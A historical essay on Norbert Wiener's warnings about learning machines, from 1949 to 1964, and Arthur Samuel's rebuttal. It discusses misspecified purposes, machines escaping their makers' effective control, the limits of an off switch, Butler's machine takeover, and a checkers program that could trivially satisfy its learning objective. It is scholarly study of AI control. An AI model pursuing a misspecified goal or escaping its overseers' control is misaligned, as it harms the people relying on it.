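# Norbert Wiener's remark that the danger of machines lies in "what man makes of it"

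## The sentence and its passage in The Human Use of Human Beings, 1949 to 1954

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book he revised in 1954, Wiener wrote that the machine's danger to society comes from what people make of it, not from the machine itself. People now quote the remark in arguments over AI takeover, the possibility of AI systems gaining control over human affairs against people's wishes.

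Cybernetics grew partly out of war work. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a control system for anti-aircraft guns, as The New York Review of Books recounts. A gun has to fire at where the aircraft will be some seconds later, and a pilot who knows about the gun has good reason not to fly straight. The system had to work out the aircraft's most probable position from its path so far. Machines of this kind depend on feedback, which means using information about an action's results to correct it. A steersman does the same at the tiller, and Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. If feedback from past results changes a machine's whole way of acting, and not only its next movement, it is a learning machine.

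Wiener set out the science in *Cybernetics*, published in October 1948. The book was reprinted five times in six months despite its hard mathematics, according to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010). In *Cybernetics*, Wiener was already gloomy about what he had started. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the new science's contribution to "the concentration of power", but he called this "a very slight hope".

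### The two editions

*The Human Use of Human Beings* covered the same ground without the equations and with more about society. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian who introduced the 1989 reprint, found that the book's two editions differ a good deal. In 1950 Wiener presented the book as a protest, warning against a "purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines and against organisations in which orders come down from above and nothing goes back up. In the 1954 preface he changed the theme to the influence on modern life of Willard Gibbs, the American physicist who helped to bring probability into physics. Heims called the result more philosophical and less political, and regretted the loss of the original's bluntness. An example of that bluntness appears in an appendix to the reprint, apparently taken from the 1950 text, where Wiener compares the FBI, in its role as political censor,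 to the Soviet secret police.

The remark about the machine's danger is on page 182 of the 1954 text, in a chapter on communication machines. The wording can be safely dated only to 1954. It may well date from 1950, since Heims describes several chapters as essentially unchanged from that year, but Wiener certainly reworked this chapter. On page 173 he mentions devices that others had built since the first edition, and on page 181 he refers to developments of the 1950s.

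### The remark and Samuel Butler

Wiener writes that the danger to society "is not from the machine itself" but comes "from what man makes of it". In the book, these words are a subordinate clause, though they look like a complete statement on their own. Wiener introduces them with "When I say that" and follows them with the main clause, "I am really underlining the warning of Samuel Butler."

In *Erewhon*, an 1872 satire by the English novelist Butler, the people of an imaginary country have wrecked their machines because a learned man persuaded them that machines were evolving and would become their masters. As Wiener summarises it, Butler imagined machines that are "otherwise unable to act" and that conquer mankind by using men as their "subordinate organs". A machine without hands can still gain control if people feed it, repair it and do what it requires. The warning Wiener underlines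 is therefore about rule by machines, which counts against reading his remark to mean that machines cannot rule.

But in the next sentence Wiener tells the reader not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, since nobody in Butler's time could understand how automata really behave, and he calls Butler's statements figures of speech. Six years earlier he had been more willing to take them literally. In an extract from *Cybernetics* in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he says that the new technology turns the dominance of the machines that Butler imagined into "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". Even there, he goes on to discuss economics. He calls the machines "mechanical slaves" and says that people who have to compete with slave labour must accept its conditions. Wiener doesn't use Butler in either book to predict that machines will seize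 power on their own initiative.

The phrase "When I say that" also shows that Wiener is restating a conclusion he has already reached. He gives his reasons for it in the preceding seven pages.

### From chess to the machine à gouverner

Those pages follow Wiener's description of aids for disabled people, including a glove that turns speech into touch. He begins them by introducing a class of machines with "some very sinister possibilities", and admits that it is curious to find the chess-playing machine among them.

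Wiener's own chess machine would examine every possible line of play for two moves ahead and choose the best position by a simple scoring method. Looking further ahead soon becomes hopeless because the number of combinations multiplies with each move. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed a better version that would score control of the board and the mutual protection of pieces as well as their number. It would also look further ahead when the position was unstable, such as when a piece was about to be captured. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that such a machine could play like a strong amateur, perhaps even like a master. A still better machine would learn by storing every game it had played and searching them for something useful. Wiener thought the time was "not yet ripe" for that, though it was probably not far off.

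Here Wiener distinguishes between constraints, which are features of a learning machine's behaviour that the builder fixes for good, and preferences, which leave room for different behaviour. If the builder does not make the rules of chess a constraint, the machine may change "without notice" into one "doing a totally different task". Nobody in this example means any harm, but the builder has left something out, and the machine no longer does what he wanted. This is close to the danger of a misspecified purpose, where the goal given to a machine differs from what its makers or users want.

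Chess mattered to Wiener because Shannon had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. The theory of games, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematics of strategy, was already making an impression in Washington. Wiener called Shannon's suggestion "a most imminent and dangerous contingency".

Wiener then turns from war to government, quoting at length from a review of *Cybernetics* that Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner* (machine for governing) that would collect information on matters such as production and markets, combine it with average human psychology, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. In its grandest form, it would cover all of a state's political decisions. Dubarle thought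 that government resembled a game in von Neumann's sense, and that the machine would make the state the best-informed player at every level. Anyone who played against the state would then have to choose between ruin and "planned co-operation", without any need for violence.

The French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), is more tentative than the English in Wiener's book. Dubarle wrote that the machine *would* define the state as the best player, where the English has "will". He also said plainly that the computing machines of the day worked by exact, deterministic schemes, but that a governing machine would have to reason in probabilities. The English sentence is so loosely worded that it suggests the existing machines already did so.

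Dubarle did not expect the machine to arrive soon. He argued that human affairs are a game with incomplete rules, and that the rules change as people react to the play; the Gallup poll had just misjudged the 1948 American election. He thought prediction could become stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses or if people willingly left their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that would be "worse than hell for every clear mind". By September 1950 he was less alarmed. Triclot quotes an article in the journal *Esprit* in which Dubarle says that the means for scientific government have hardly begun to exist, and that there is time to think about it.

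Wiener's comment on the review contains the argument that the famous remark sums up. He fears that machines like the *machine à gouverner*, "though helpless by themselves", may be used by one person or a group to gain more control over everyone else. He does not fear that the machine will gain "autonomous control over humanity", because it is "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth part of the independent, purposive behaviour of a human being. He adds that political leaders may seek the same control without any machine, through techniques as narrow and as indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. His fear about the machines is of misuse, in which people use a machine as they intend and harm others with it. The passage therefore supports reading the remark as a warning about machines in the wrong hands.

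But Wiener discounts autonomy because of a limitation of the machines of his time. He writes that "the weakness that saves us so far from being dominated by it" is that the machine "cannot yet take into account the vast range of probability" in human life. A machine could dominate only a society in the last stages of entropy, he continues, by which he means one where all differences between individuals have disappeared, and "fortunately we have not yet reached such a state". The words "so far" and "yet" limit his reassurance to the present. It could stop being true if machines became good enough to cope with human variety, or if people became so uniform that a crude machine could dominate them.

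Wiener thought that something of the second sort was under way. Both sides in the Cold War were applying the theory of games, and he suspected that the Russians had improved on it by accounting for how easily the players tire. He therefore concluded that "a sort of machine à gouverner" was already running on both sides. It consisted of a mechanical technique and "a machine-like group of men" who used it, rather than a single device that made policy. The remark about the machine's danger comes two paragraphs later.

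### Know-what, wishes and the djinnee

After discussing Butler, Wiener says that America has plenty of "know-how" but is short of "know-what", the ability to decide what its purposes should be. He tells of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music.

People who lack know-what, he says, will accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the "motives and principles" behind them. Delegation here means handing a decision to a machine and no longer examining how it decides. It can do harm without anyone intending it, and the person who delegates may be the one who suffers, as in Wiener's example, W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes on a magic paw for a sum of money. Soon afterwards a man from his son's employer comes to the door with exactly that sum, as consolation for the son's death in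 the factory.

Wiener applies the story to decision-making machines that cannot learn. Such a machine is "completely literal-minded", and he warns against letting it decide our conduct unless we have first examined the laws of its action. The first danger in the example is a misspecified purpose, because the father asked only for money when he also wanted to keep his son. The second is delegation, handing over the decision without inspection, which turns a badly worded wish into a disaster.

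Wiener compares the learning machine to the angry djinnee that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*. A machine that learns, and decides on the basis of what it has learned, "will in no way be obliged" to decide as we would have done, or in a way that we can accept. This comes only three pages after the remark that the danger is not from the machine itself. Wiener evidently saw no contradiction, since he immediately goes on to blame the person. He warns that a man who throws his responsibility on the machine, "whether it can learn or not", will find it coming back to him on the whirlwind. He holds people responsible throughout the chapter, but here the machine makes the unwelcome decision, and nobody intended it. If "what man makes of it" covers this case too, the remark is about much more than bad people with powerful tools.

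At the end of the chapter, Wiener says that by machines he has meant more than those with "brains of brass and thews of iron". He also counts bureaus, armies and corporations as machines when they use people as cogs instead of as responsible human beings. Such organizations can grant a wish as literally as the monkey's paw, and we can delegate to them just as blindly. Because their parts are people, it is hard to draw a clean line between machine and man.

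### A newspaper essay and an article

Wiener had described the danger of machines that follow instructions literally more directly in 1949, in an essay that almost nobody saw. *The New York Times* had asked him to explain what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. *M.I.T. Scholar's 1949 Essay on Machine Age Is Found* (Markoff, 2013) reports that the Sunday editor disliked the first draft, Wiener wrote a second, and the paper then asked for the first one again to combine the two. By then Wiener was in Mexico and the draft was in his office at MIT, and he gave up. A scholar working on Karl Popper found the essay in Wiener's papers in December 2012. MIT's archive labels its typescript of the essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), as version 3.

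Much of the essay is about work. Wiener expected machines to make the routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price", and foresaw great cruelty if employers kept valuing people as they did. He then turns to the story of the monkey's paw. The machines "will do what we ask them to do", he writes, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". (His better-known sentence about the purpose put into a machine comes from a 1960 essay.) In 1949 he was blunter about machines that learn than he was in the book. He held that "every degree of independence we give the machine" brings "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He added that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle, and that we have no reason to expect such machines "to be well disposed to us".

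Wiener sounds much calmer in "The Future of Automatic Machinery", an article from the early 1950s. He says there that the dangers of the machine are "not those of an independent will" but those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who later judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified, quotes these lines in comments with the same title (Samuel, 1981).

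This is the nearest thing to the famous remark in Wiener's other writing of the period, and it fits the 1949 essay better than it first appears to. A machine can act against our wishes without having a will, if experience has changed its behaviour in a direction that nobody checked. The genie's ill will is harder to reconcile with the essay, unless it is only a figure of speech like Butler's. Samuel attributed the article's calm to a belief that computers would always be severely limited, because they took up so much more space than a brain for what they could do. But "always" is Samuel's word. In the sentence he quotes, Wiener uses the present tense, saying that the machine "is at a much lower level of organization and complexity" than the human organism. He later used the same tense when he called the *machine à gouverner* too crude to fear.

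## Wiener's 1960 essay on machines that learn

By the end of the 1950s a computer could learn to beat its own programmer at checkers, and Wiener returned to the question of how far people could control such machines. He lectured on it at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published his adaptation of the lecture on 6 May 1960. The essay, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), is four pages long, and much of it is about board games.

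Wiener begins by rejecting "in its entirety" the popular belief that a machine cannot be original because only what someone put into it can come out. People often took this to mean that a man-made machine must always stay subject to man, who can step in at any moment and change what it is doing. On those grounds, he says, many had dismissed the dangers and flatly contradicted Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

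Wiener himself thinks that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which may make them dangerous as well as effective. He grants that we may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour we could never understand. But understanding takes time, and we may need longer to work out what a machine is doing than the machine needs to do it. We may even need generations. The machine only has to be faster than its makers, not more intelligent, for this to matter. Wiener compares us to a driver who sees the danger but hits the wall before he can react.

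So the popular belief could be true and still give no protection. A person may have written every instruction in a program and still be unable to work out the consequences soon enough to stop them.

### From checkers to a war game

Wiener turned to games because they offered a working example of a machine that had surpassed its programmer. He first set aside von Neumann's theory of games, in which each player looks for the best move against the best possible replies through to the end of the game. This works for ticktacktoe, but nobody can carry it out in checkers, and it may not be good advice against a fallible opponent. Wiener's example is Admiral Nelson, who could be bold because he knew from the continental navies' record that they were inexperienced. If he had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have fought a long, indecisive war and might have lost it.

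Good players therefore learn from experience, and Wiener describes several levels of this learning. The lowest is tactics, the choice of a move in the current game. Above it is strategy, which a player improves by studying the record of many games. At a further level, the player judges how much of that record still counts. Old games lose their value as chess theory develops, although a shrewd player may foresee that a current fashion is about to fail and return to an older style. Each higher level requires studying a longer past. Wiener compares the levels to Bertrand Russell's logical types, a hierarchy of classes, classes of classes and so on, and thinks it futile to look for a policy that is best on all of them at once.

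A simple game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to such things as the pieces it gains and their freedom to move, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time to examine past games and calculate which weights would have best fitted the games that were won.

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine gives 5 points for a captured piece and 1 point for each move open to it. A capture that removes six of its open moves scores 5 − 6 = −1, so the machine plays a quiet move that scores 0. It then reviews past games, in which open moves contributed less to winning than their weight implied, and halves that weight. The same capture now scores 5 − 3 = 2, so the machine takes the piece. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not choose the new weight or the new move.

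According to Wiener, such checkers machines could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. The abstract of Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* gives a shorter time, 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them. But they were clumsy in the end game, because they kept the same strategy when few pieces were left and manoeuvring mattered more than attack. At chess, where the opening also needs its own strategy, machines were only respectable amateurs. Some of Wiener's friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction.

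A machine that escapes control at checkers is harmless, but Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would be used to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons change so quickly that the lessons would be out of date. It would have to train on a war game, as staff officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning it.

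If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, Wiener warned, the machine may well produce a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything we care about, even national survival. For example, the rules might award points for each enemy base destroyed and subtract nothing for the loss of one's own cities. Every part of the machine would be working properly, but because its purpose was misspecified, it would be more dangerous if it learned to play this game well than if it played badly.

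### The clever slave

Wiener then turns to slavery, which he says is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because an owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and obedient. He writes, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposes that many Greek philosophers enslaved to less intelligent Romans must have directed their masters instead of obeying them. Likewise, he argues that as machines become more efficient and operate at a higher "psychological level", the catastrophe that Butler foresaw, the dominance of the machine, "comes nearer and nearer".

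The Greek slave had wishes of his own, and Wiener gives no reason to think a machine would. But part of the argument still holds without them. A master who takes his slave's advice without being able to follow the reasoning is no longer making the decision himself. He has delegated it, which would give the slave control even if the slave were perfectly loyal. This dominance is milder than the example first suggests, because a master who noticed what had happened could start deciding for himself again.

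Wiener also thought the threat was limited. The human brain was still far better than any machine at the higher levels of policy, because it could reorganise itself instead of relying on speed and accuracy. Machines of the first level worked very well, but engineers were only beginning to build those of the second, whose policy improves with learning. Wiener would not say exactly where the brain's advantage began, and he saw no definite limit to the level machines might reach. He thought that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better, though that level might keep rising.

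### Why an off switch is not enough

Wiener argues that an owner's power to switch off a machine is useless without the information that it needs stopping, because human action depends on feedback. He compares the owner to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot coordinate them.

*Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) describes one such patient. Disease has damaged the part of his spinal cord that carries sensation, so he can no longer sense the position of his legs through his joints, muscles and soles. He can move his legs on request, but he watches them as he walks and falls over if a doctor blindfolds him. The same chapter describes how engineers solve a similar problem on the railways. A signalman who pulls a lever cannot assume that the switch on the track has moved, since it may have frozen. Railways therefore fit each switch and signal with a "telltale", a device that reports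 its actual position to the signal tower.

It is hard to know what a learning machine's telltale should report. Wiener says that when a machine learns, its designer and operator lose "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. The word "effective" is important because a programmer could print out and read a checkers machine's new weights, but still not see in time which of its moves was going to beat him.

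Wiener put the point more sharply in a chapter he added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* in 1961. He writes that he had often heard that learning machines could bring no new dangers, because their owners could always switch them off. "But can we?" he asks. To do so effectively, we must know whether the danger point has come, and building the machine does not guarantee that we will. He offers as proof the checkers program, which beats the programmer who built every part of it.

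### The bottle factory

The essay's most ordinary example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Wiener says the owner may go bankrupt from the enormous stock of unsaleable bottles the factory makes before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. The six months is the only figure Wiener gives, so all the numbers below are invented.

Say that the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 80,000, that each bottle costs 10 cents to make, and that unsold bottles are worthless. The loss is then:

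cost per bottle × (daily output − daily sales) × days until the owner stops production

The factory wastes 20,000 bottles a day, at a cost of $2,000. After 180 days, roughly Wiener's six months, the owner has 3.6 million unwanted bottles and has lost $360,000. If he had $300,000 in reserve, it ran out on day 150, a month before he found out about the problem.

Now let the program get better at its job and double the output, while sales stay where they were.

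| Daily output | Unsold bottles per day | Loss if the owner notices after 7 days | Loss if he notices after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | $14,000 | $360,000 |
| 200,000 | 120,000 | $84,000 | $2,160,000 |

Doubling the output multiplies the daily loss by six, because none of the extra bottles sell. The $300,000 reserve now lasts 25 days. To keep his loss to the original $360,000, the owner would have to notice within 30 days instead of 180. He needs the sales figures sooner with a faster machine, but they don't arrive any earlier.

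Nobody in the example wishes anyone harm. The owner wants to make money, the program raises output as he asked, and the off switch works on all 180 days. The mistake is in the purpose he gave the program, which ignores sales. Speed and delay only determine how much that mistake costs. The owner could protect himself by correcting the purpose, so that production stops when the warehouse is full, or by fitting a telltale, such as a daily count of unsold stock.

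The example is weaker because both remedies are so easy. Six months of unsold bottles are hard to overlook, and a factory that runs at full capacity has not learned anything. The example supports what Wiener says about feedback, but it doesn't show that machines outgrow their makers' understanding, for which he relies on checkers. The war machine would combine the two problems, and its makers might get no warning before the war began.

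### The purpose put into the machine

After the factory example, Wiener turns to his usual fables. He retells "The Monkey's Paw" and the story of the fisherman and the genie, and adds "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener remarks that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

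He concludes from the stories that we should expect disastrous results whenever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose without fully communicating what it is. People who work together can usually leave a good deal unsaid. An employee told to make as many bottles as possible would probably ask questions when the warehouse filled up. Someone who instructs a machine has to put into words or numbers what he would never need to tell another person.

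The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) traces the field of AI alignment to Wiener's next sentence. He writes that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, we must be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". This requirement applies only to machines that we can't watch and stop in time, since with others we can discover a bad purpose by trying it out. Wiener gives no method for getting the purpose right beforehand.

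In the last part of the essay, Wiener applies the same reasoning to scientists. A learning machine is dangerous partly because it is so much faster than the person in charge of it, but he expects trouble whenever two partners work at very different speeds, whichever is slower. In science the individual is the fast partner. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist sees very little of that development and has to use imagination to judge where it is going. Wiener accepts that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he does not accept that the faster we rush to use our new powers, the better.

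### The essay beside the 1954 passage

In 1954, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener thought it too early to design a chess machine that learned. By 1960, machines were learning checkers well enough to defeat the people who had programmed them. Wiener then dropped his reassurance that machines were far too crude to gain control over humanity. He kept only the point that the brain had an advantage at the higher levels, and he expected that advantage to shrink.

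Wiener also took Butler more seriously. In 1954 he had called Butler's statements figures of speech. In the 1960 essay he criticised people for dismissing Butler's prediction, and described the dominance of the machine as an approaching catastrophe.

In 1954 Wiener mainly feared that people would misuse machines, but such people are almost absent from the 1960 essay. It has no *machine à gouverner* and no ruler who wants one. The factory owner ruins himself, and the war machine destroys the country that built it. The owner and the country both suffer because they misspecified a purpose and handed over a decision they could not check.

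Wiener's use of the fables also changed. In 1954 the monkey's paw had stood for literal-minded machines that cannot learn, and the djinnee for machines that can. In 1960 he grouped both stories with tales about literal-minded magic, although the djinnee, who has vowed to kill his rescuer, does not fit that description well. By 1961 he was saying explicitly that learning machines are literal-minded too. This fits the checkers program better than the djinnee did, because experience changes how the program plays but not the aim its programmer gave it. On this view, learning makes a badly chosen purpose more dangerous because the machine gets better at achieving it.

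In 1954 Wiener had advised examining a literal-minded machine before trusting it with decisions, but this was no longer enough. If a machine rewrites its own strategy faster than we can follow, we cannot learn everything it will do by examining it beforehand.

Wiener still held people responsible for the danger of machines. Apart from the slave and the genie, everything in the essay that has a purpose was given it by a person. People write the rules of the war game and tell the factory to maximise production, just as the father in "The Monkey's Paw" chose his own wish.

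### Did Wiener reverse himself?

The best argument that he did concerns control. In 1954 he considered the danger that a machine might gain control over humanity on its own, and said that this was not what made the machine frightening. In 1960 he rebuked people who "flatly" contradicted the idea. The slave argument goes further, because it attributes the danger to the machine's intelligence, not to anything its owner does wrong. At least some people at the time thought he was warning about rule by machines. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, press reports presented him as a new and better-educated Butler. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, takes the essay to symbolise the beginning of a new conception of man and machine, in which the domination that Butler had imagined became a reality. That goes too far, since Wiener wrote only that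 the catastrophe was coming nearer.

Wiener's 1960 essay can be read as extending his old view. In 1954 he had qualified his reassurance with "so far" and "yet", so he did not contradict himself when he said six years later that the danger was approaching. Much of the later argument was also already in place, since both the 1954 chapter and the unpublished essay of 1949 had warned that learning machines might act against our wishes.

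Wiener saw it as the same argument. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he says that he is repeating material from *The Human Use of Human Beings* to bring it out "more precisely in its new context of learning machines". He adds in the preface that the social dangers he had warned of in both books have "risen well above the horizon". This is good evidence about the fables, the material he was repeating, but weaker evidence about control, because he does not mention his earlier reassurance. In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), the journalist Doug Hill connects the essay's concern with speed and lost understanding to a distrust of certainty that Wiener had already expressed at the age of ten, in a paper called "The Theory of Ignorance". But a lifelong distrust of certainty would fit either reading, since Wiener would have had it in 1954 as much as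 in 1960.

The second case is stronger. Between the two texts, Wiener greatly changed his estimate of how close machines were to being dangerous, while hardly changing his view of what would make them so. But the extension strains the famous remark, because by 1960 "what man makes of" the machine has to cover a factory owner who meant no harm, gave an order that seemed sensible, and could have switched the machine off at any time if he had known he needed to.

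## Arthur Samuel's reply and Wiener's last statements, 1960 to 1964

Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), an engineer at the computer maker IBM, wrote the checkers program that was Wiener's favourite example, and he thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. *Science* published his reply, which he called a refutation, on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's essay. Both men based their arguments on the same few hours of checkers.

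### The checkers program

Samuel took up checkers to raise money. In the late 1940s he worked at the University of Illinois, which had $110,000 for a computer and needed more. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled planning to build a small machine in a few months, have it beat the winner of a championship match in a neighbouring town, and go back to the trustees with the publicity. "How naive can one be?" he added. Nearly two years later he had a program, but the computer still existed only on paper. He took the project to IBM, gave the program a learning feature partly to make it look respectable, and ran his experiments at night on new machines on the test floor.

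No computer could play checkers by following every line to the end. In his 1959 paper, Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10^40 choices, and that a machine examining three of them every billionth of a second would need 10^21 centuries. His program looked ahead at least three moves, and further when a capture was pending. It scored the resulting positions and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. If one move leads to a score of +20 when the opponent blunders but −7 when he replies well, and another leads to +3 at worst, the program plays the second move.

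The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + (weight 1 × feature 1) + … + (weight 16 × feature 16)

Samuel supplied 38 features, each comparing the two sides on something such as mobility or control of the centre. The program used 16 at a time, kept the other 22 in reserve, and regularly replaced the feature proving least useful.

Samuel's program adjusted its weights during play, not between games as in Wiener's description. After each move it compared the score it had given the earlier position with a new score from looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, so the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections, and a feature with a record three times as good as another's got eight times the weight. For practice the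 program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game, while Beta kept the same ones throughout. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha did badly three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that its weights had been changing in the wrong direction.

In the first series of tests, the program played very poorly at first but became what Samuel called "a better-than-average player" within 28 games. The games averaged 68 moves, usually limited to about 30 seconds each, so the series took at most about 16 hours. This roughly agrees with the times Wiener and Samuel gave for the program to overtake its programmer, both less than a day.

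Wiener overrated the program's strength. Papert (1968) quotes him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* as saying that checkers programs were already recognised as better than a master up to the end game. Years later, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that even after large improvements the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he admitted that ordinary players had learned to steer it into positions where it played very badly. But Wiener's argument needed only a machine that could beat the person who programmed it, and Samuel agreed that he had one.

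### "A machine is not a genie"

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone has put into it comes out. A newspaper version that Freethink reproduces includes the words "Wiener to the contrary", and Wiener had indeed rejected this belief "in its entirety". According to Samuel, a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or else "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

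In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He also wrote there that to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine", a paradox he was still quoting in 1983.

Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) explains the reasoning behind the paradox most clearly. Samuel expected programs that would change their own rules, and then change the way they changed them. He also expected machines to design more powerful machines. This didn't worry him, because he thought a machine could do these things only after somebody had shown it how. A person would have to write the top layer of rules, however many layers there were, and would need to understand enough to write it. Machines could therefore advance only after the people who made them had advanced, and Samuel thought that people's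 control would grow with their understanding.

This is a good answer to Wiener's comparison with a clever slave, who has wishes that his master never gave him. The checkers program also supports it on one important point. The program could change the weight of every other feature, but Samuel himself fixed piece advantage as good and described this as part of the instructions defining the task. If the programmer reverses the sign of that feature, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and learning only makes it better at giving pieces away.

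### Origin, foresight and control

But the reversed sign is awkward for Samuel too, because a programmer could reverse it by accident, and the machine would then work faultlessly towards losing. The programmer would have put in everything that came out, but intended none of it. Samuel's reply treats what people put in and what they intend as the same thing, and his own paper records a case where they differed. During part of his second series of tests, a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights, although the computer was following its instructions correctly.

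A footnote in the paper describes a subtler problem. The program learned by making its score for the present position agree with the score it got by looking ahead. Samuel noticed that a program could make the two agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes, and learn nothing about checkers. He prevented this by forcing the program to count pieces. This is a small example of a misspecified purpose, and Samuel deserves credit for spotting it. But checkers has a few simple rules, and his argument doesn't guarantee that people will spot every such problem in a harder task.

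Samuel's claim that understanding must come first is only half true of his own program. He could fully explain how it searched for good weights, but he had to wait for the results to learn what those weights were. His abstract describes them as "unknown and unspecified". In the first tests, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed.

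Samuel also explained to Burck why he lost. The machine had no knowledge that a person couldn't have, he said, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. Samuel meant this to make the machine seem less impressive, but it is nearly Wiener's argument, since a person who needs years to check a move can't check it during the game.

Samuel did have firm control of the program. He could restore an earlier set of weights by hand "if it becomes apparent" that the learning had gone wrong, and he had a way of finding out. He switched the learning off, took the program through published games between masters, and calculated

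C = (L − H) / (L + H)

where L is the number of legal moves the program rated below the master's move and H the number it rated above. If it puts eight moves below and two above, C is 0.6, which is about what his best scoring formula achieved in the early tests. This is just the kind of telltale that Wiener had asked for. It worked because checkers has masters whose games are in books, and because a bad game costs nothing. The makers of Wiener's war machine would have neither advantage.

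By allowing for "subsidiary intentions", Samuel therefore conceded most of what Wiener needed. Samuel had given the checkers program its main intention, which was to win. Holding the centre, for example, was a subsidiary aim that the program could adopt, drop or reverse without his involvement. If a machine can derive aims in this way, the person who wrote the rules may not know what it is aiming at now. Such a machine could sacrifice cities on the way to winning a war game on points. But deriving aims does not give a machine a final purpose of its own, so Samuel was right to object to Wiener's slaves and genies, which had encouraged readers to imagine one.

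Wiener's argument about speed requires neither magic nor the belief that human will is an illusion, so Samuel's choice between the two doesn't answer it. Some of Samuel's colleagues would also have been comfortable with a mechanical view of people. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, considered man no more and no less determinate than a computer, with genes supplying the first program and experience the rest. If they were right, a machine could get all its rules from outside and still have as much of a will as a person has.

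Samuel admitted one apparent exception to his argument, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. Researchers were already building devices that learned by strengthening their own connections, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which recognised letters and numbers. Samuel guessed that copying the brain this way was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that the parts would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But his own article gives the brain 10 billion cells with 100 connections each, which would cost about $10 billion at those prices. The exception now looks more important than the rest of Samuel's argument, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, much closer to the Perceptron than to the checkers program.

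### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener completed *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), his last book on these questions, in August 1963, drawing on lectures at Yale and a seminar in France. It cites Samuel's 1959 paper but not his reply, so there is no sign that Wiener was answering him. Still, one passage addresses the objection that the designer built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. Wiener grants that this is "true in one sense", but denies that the designer must have foreseen all the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them in his own machine, Wiener argues, he could easily have beaten it, but for a considerable period it beat him "rather consistently".

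In 1960 Wiener had rejected this belief outright. Now he accepted a version of it and argued that it settled nothing about foresight, which is a much easier position to defend. He also conceded that Samuel was no expert, and that Samuel could win again after some instruction and practice. (Burck, writing in October 1964, has the program winning consistently; it may have improved by then.)

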